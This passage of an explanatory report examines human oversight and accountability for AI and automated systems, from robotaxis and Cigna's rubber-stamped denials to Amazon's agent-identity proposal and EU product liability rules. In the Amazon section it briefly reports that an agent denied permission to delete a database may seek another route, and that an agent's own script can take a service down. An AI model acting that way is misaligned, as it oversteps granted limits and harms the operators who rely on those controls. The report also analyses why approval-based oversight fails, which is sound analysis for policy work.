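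That is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It comes from the company, but US regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check much of it. Fewer injuries probably also mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same percentage. Average drivers would have about 1.2 deaths over 96 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none, so a record of no deaths over that distance would prove little. Someone also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person.

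An average can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. The cars hit no one, so these cases didn't appear in the crash rate. The district knew about them because its buses had cameras.

Cruise's permit lasted a few months. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said it had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. The state could act quickly because it had kept the power to suspend the permits and didn't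 need to prove that the cars were worse than human drivers on average.

### Four conditions for reducing inspection

The four cases differ in almost everything, but their successes and failures point to the same conditions:

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A measured baseline | The USDA surveyed chickens before it set a *Salmonella* standard | Utah has no published error rate for doctors' renewals |
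| Outside access to data | The USDA took its own samples | Cruise left the dragging out of its report |
| Power to stop | California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks | A court kept the USDA from closing Supreme Beef |
| A return to inspection when results worsen | Utah's newer pilots go back to full review after a severe event | Doctronic's agreement leaves this to the state's discretion |

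Companies are most likely to resist the first condition, because it means measuring how often their own staff make errors. Suppose a lender asks its regulator to let the credit agent decide small loans without a clerk. If the agent departs from the lending criteria in 2% of cases, the regulator needs to know whether clerks do so in 1% or 5%.

Being able to return to inspection costs the most, because the lender has to keep trained clerks available. The lender should also agree with the regulator in advance on which result triggers the return, since a company that has already let its reviewers go has a strong incentive to dispute a bad month's results.

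### Where AI differs from a steriliser

Engineers can measure, in minutes, the rate at which heat kills spores and extrapolate to a one-in-a-million chance that a spore survives. Nothing comparable predicts how often a language model will misread a loan application, so a claim about its error rate can't extend far beyond the cases somebody has judged. AI is closer to the filling line, where the manufacturer can only run the process thousands of times and count the failures.

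The filling line also stays the same between tests, apart from its staff, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model. A regulator could treat a new model like a new steriliser and require full validation again, or it could authorise certain changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Driverless cars have this problem too, because Waymo's millions of miles were driven using a series of software versions.

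Some AI errors are also much harder to notice than a crash. A collision leaves a damaged car and usually a report, but an applicant whom the credit agent wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. A lack of reported adverse events is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a lender or a prescription service than for a robotaxi company. Fraudsters also study a lender's rules and adapt to them, whereas a manufacturer can publish its sterilisation temperature without changing how spores behave.

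AI is easier to validate than a drug in one respect. Testing a bottle for sterility destroys it, but a reviewer can examine a loan decision without affecting it, and the lender can run thousands of old applications through a new model before any customer depends on the result. Unlike an inspector of infusions or chickens, a regulator could keep a confidential set of these applications and run every new version of the model on it.

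## Decide who answers when an error gets through

Even if a regulator accepts a controlled process, some errors will reach customers. The stricter review of large refund claims misses 4 of the agent's 20 errors each month. After each one, someone has to repay the customer, explain the decision and remove the cause, and someone may deserve a penalty. Human review puts a name on every decision, but that may not settle who should answer for an error, because the named person may have had little control over what went wrong.

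### What a reviewer does besides catching errors

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the US law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person in the loop can serve:

| Role | At the refund desk |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | The clerk stops wrong refunds |
| Resilience | The clerk takes over when the agent breaks down |
| Justificatory | The clerk gives reasons for a refusal |
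| Dignitary | A customer with an unusual story gets a hearing |
| Accountability | The clerk bears the consequences of a wrong decision |
| Stand-in | The clerk's presence serves as proof that the company takes care |
| Friction | The agent can't pay 1,000 refunds in a minute |
| Warm body | The clerk keeps a job |
| Interface | The clerk helps customers deal with the agent |

They criticise laws that require a human without specifying the human's role, because different roles need different working conditions. A clerk who has to close 60 claims an hour may correct some errors but can't give claimants a hearing. The catch rate measures only the corrective role, so a clerk who catches few errors may still be useful in another role, which the company should be able to name.

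A customer who wants to contest a decision needs someone who will give reasons and listen. Blog of the APA (2023) points out that a person refused by a computer can't usefully challenge or blame it, and may not know whom to appeal to. A 1979 IBM training manual, revisited in IBM's *AI decision-making*, concludes that because a computer can never be held accountable, it must never make a management decision. That goes further than the argument supports. Customers need someone who can explain and reverse a decision, but that person doesn't have to approve every decision beforehand.

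### Is a person owed a human decision?

Some people hold that certain decisions require human judgment even if a machine makes fewer errors. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends a version of this view in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), based on individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits. An algorithm judges a case by features it shares with earlier ones. Suppose a loan applicant missed three payments while in hospital. If the credit agent has data only on the missed payments, it can't consider the reason for them, however accurate it is on average.

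Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human decision-makers also rely on categories, and their reasoning can be hard to inspect. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. Green accepts parts of both arguments. He thinks that a general right may be inadvisable but that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgment.

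Measured error rates can be used to estimate how many more wrong decisions such a right would cause. Suppose the credit agent gets 1% of 10,000 applications wrong and clerks would get 3% wrong. Having clerks decide every application would produce 200 more wrong decisions. Having them decide only for the 500 applicants who ask would produce 10 more, and those applicants have chosen the risk themselves. Clerks may also do better than usual on these cases if applicants ask because something in their history needs explaining.

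Error rates can't settle whether judging someone only by statistical comparison wrongs them, even if the result is correct. Anyone who thinks it does has a reason to accept extra errors to have a human decide, particularly in criminal sentencing. For a $50 refund, a human decision on request seems enough.

### Cigna's doctors and their 1.2 seconds

A right to human judgment does little good if the person responsible approves decisions without examining them. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that compared patients' diagnoses with lists of tests and procedures the company would pay for. When a diagnosis and a treatment didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica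 that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine care, and that nobody loses treatment, since the check happens after the care is given. Patients can still end up with the bill. The doctors couldn't have weighed each patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, and they mainly provided signatures as proof of a medical review. Their speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, though, since a simple list may be right most of the time.

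The option to appeal wouldn't have helped most patients with a wrong denial. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. If the same share of customers contested the refund agent's 100 wrong refusals a month, the company would learn of five.

### The moral crumple zone

Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe keeping a human in the loop as one practical answer to "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and it is unclear who is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained in 2019 why this can be unfair to the human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

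The case of Uber's test driver fits her description in most respects. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

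The investigators also found several faults in Uber's system:

- The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Uber had switched off the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, while its own system was driving.
- Uber's software delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.
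- A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.
- Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible for the crash. Watching the road was her job, and the investigators named her distraction as the immediate cause. But the crash also followed from a design that depended on one person watching a car that rarely needed help. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at that kind of task within half an hour. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving business, but no one who chose the design faced a criminal charge.

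Green describes a similar response after police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving detectives such an unreliable tool.

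These cases were not a random sample, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. Experiments do suggest that people tend to blame the operator. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in cars with shared control. When the human and the machine both made an error, people blamed the machine less. In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), Tschider proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, such as the system's designers.

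### Amazon's proposal: accountability from end to end

In June 2026, three months after the outages on Amazon's retail site, Amazon Security vice president Eric Brandwine argued against relying on human approvals. He expects approval fatigue to set in quickly, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the activity log records that the agent acted on a person's behalf, rather than that the person acted. Whoever deploys an agent answers for the damage it does, for example when a script of its own making takes a service down. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Brandwine doesn't claim these controls are foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database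 may look for another way, and he says that explaining the reason for a ban works much better than the ban alone.

Separate identities let investigators tell whether a person or the agent deleted a file, which they can't do if the agent uses its owner's login. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, adds questions that a company should be able to answer from its records, including who authorised the whole transaction and whether the agent did only what its owners had configured it to do.

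But a record of ownership doesn't show that the owner had control. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that naming one owner for each agent could create a new crumple zone, because that employee may not have designed the system or had much power to stop it. Two-thirds of the technology chiefs in an IBM survey (2026) said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. If executives have this problem, a junior engineer who starts an agent with default settings probably has it too. Brandwine's rule is fair when the engineer chose the agent's task and permissions, but much less fair if the supplier changed the model overnight.

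IBM has gone further and called reliance on humans in the loop "liability laundering", The Next Web reports. The company wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development instead. The phrase describes Cigna's signatures well, but it could also apply to software that replaces reviewers. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* argues that automated governance platforms can produce clean compliance reports while depending on the same kind of unstable models they monitor.

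Both companies also have a commercial interest. Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that a person who approves every action slows down the agents Amazon wants its customers to use. Amazon also sells an AI recruiter that interviews applicants with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. In October 2026 IBM announced tools that show who owns each agent and trace what it does (IBM's *Artificial intelligence news*, 2026). The experiments on vigilance and approval support Brandwine's criticism regardless of Amazon's interest, but Amazon has published much less evidence that its alternative lets fewer errors through.

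### Make leaders justify the system first

Green would assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The written justification and public approval that he wants for government algorithms make up what he calls "institutional oversight". An agency's leaders start by asking whether the use is acceptable at all. If it is, the role of the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

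| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

Small refunds belong in the bottom left once the company has measured the agent's error rate. Loans for people in unusual hardship belong on the right, even if the agent is accurate on ordinary applications.

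Green suggests testing whether people and the algorithm work well together through laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, and through monitoring once it is in use. As an example of public approval, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

A police chief who had signed the justification for a system would find it harder to blame a detective for its errors. Preparing the justification takes time, though, and a city council may not be able to judge the evidence. The justification can also become outdated when the supplier replaces the model, so the agency would need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Green wrote for governments, but a company's board could ask for the same document and make an executive sign it.

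### If nobody gets the blame, does anybody answer?

Process improvement needs people to report mistakes, and people who expect punishment hide them. Many software companies therefore hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, which look for causes in the system instead of culprits. Deming's distinction between the faults of workers and those of management supports this practice.

Critics object that blaming the system for an error can easily leave nobody accountable. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* reports that when audiences are asked who should be accountable for AI, two of the most common answers are "no one" and "everyone". AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum", which arises partly because no single actor controls every step that leads to the harm. At the refund desk, a supplier trains the model, an engineer writes the instructions and someone in another department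 maintains the policy pages. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed to a wrong refusal.

A company can separate reporting an error from the duty to fix it. The engineer who reports a mistake faces no penalty for it. The manager who receives the report has a deadline for removing the cause and must explain any missed deadline to an auditor. For this to work, the auditor must be independent of the manager and must choose cases at random.

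Executives can have personal duties too. In the UK, regulators can penalise a senior bank manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a banking regulator, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. The regulator didn't have to show that he had personally made a technical error.

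Liability gives companies another reason to prevent errors, because they have to pay for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, despite Google's defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously (Software Architecture Gathering, *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability*, 2026).

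Liability is a weak incentive when victims don't know they were harmed. The refund agent's 100 wrong refusals cost customers $14,000 a month. If only 5% of those customers claim their money, the company pays $700 and keeps the rest. Random audits are therefore necessary even where the law is clear, because they find the other 95 customers.

Victims also need evidence. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the records needed to reconstruct it. A company that rents its model should secure access to those records in the contract.

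### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Manufacturers are liable for a defective product even if they were not careless. The text of the law, the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), extends this liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells someone else's system under its own brand. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

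A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. The directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes a machine user makes through lack of concentration. For example, an AI system that controls home heating might ask its owner to approve every change. After 50 harmless requests, the owner approves one that turns the heating off in freezing weather, and the pipes burst. The maker could argue that the owner agreed, but approval fatigue is well known, so a court might find the system defective because it is safe only when its owner reads every request. No court has yet applied the new rules to such a case.

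Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after the sale, as long as they can update it. They can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. A product counts as new if an update or an AI system's own learning substantially changes it. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product, although member states may restrict this defence.

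Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by not keeping the logs that the law requires. In technically complex cases, it may be enough to show that a defect is likely. A manufacturer that measures errors, records changes and tests each version will have much more evidence to show the court.

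The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Error | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A medical AI system's defect injures a patient | Yes |
| The heating system causes burst pipes in a home | Yes |
| The deletion agent erases a customer's family photos | Yes, unless the customer can get them back at no cost |
| The deletion agent erases files that a customer uses for work | No |
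| The refund agent refuses a valid claim | No, because the customer loses only money |
| The credit agent discriminates against an applicant | No, not by itself |

Customers wrongly refused a refund must therefore rely on their contract or on consumer law, and rejected loan applicants on laws such as those against discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause. The new rules don't change that. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help with claims based on fault. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers are now divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

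### Duties for the refund agent

The refund company can assign each duty to whoever has the power to carry it out:

| Who | Duty | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Repay customers for wrong refusals, whoever or whatever caused them | It tells customers to blame the agent or its supplier |
| Chief operating officer | Sign the case for using the agent; pay for review and repairs | The error rate exceeds the agreed limit and the officer does nothing |
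| Head of refunds, who owns the agent | Keep errors within the limit; pause the agent if necessary | A known cause remains after its deadline |
| Reviewer of large claims | Read the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the agent's | The reviewer approves a claim without opening the receipt |
| Engineer | Test each change and get a second person's approval | The engineer bypasses the approval or weakens a test |
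| Complaints officer | Rehear contested decisions, give reasons and reverse wrong ones | The officer repeats the agent's answer without reading the file |
| Auditor, who reports to the board | Sample decisions at random and test reviewers with planted errors | The refund team chooses the sample |
| Model supplier, by contract | Give notice of new versions and provide records | The model changes without notice |

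A reviewer can miss an error without being at fault. If reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each error, they have a 99% chance of missing at least one of the 20 errors on large claims each month. If the company punished someone for every missed error, it would be sending warning letters like those at Deming's trucking company. A reviewer who had ten minutes for a claim and could open the receipt on the screen should answer for not doing so, but if a manager allows only 58 seconds per claim, the manager should answer for what the reviewer misses.

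Suppose an engineer restores a backup that brings back last year's policy page. Over ten days, the agent wrongly refuses 30 small claims. Two customers complain, and the complaints officer reads their files, apologises and pays them. The agent's log shows which version of the policy it used, so staff can find the other 28 customers and pay them before they complain.

The engineer had tested the change and a colleague had approved it, so neither faces a penalty. The head of refunds gets two weeks to make sure restoring a backup can't bring back old pages. If it happens again after that, the head of refunds has to explain why to the board. If the head of refunds asked for an engineer to do the work and the chief operating officer refused, the chief operating officer has to explain instead.
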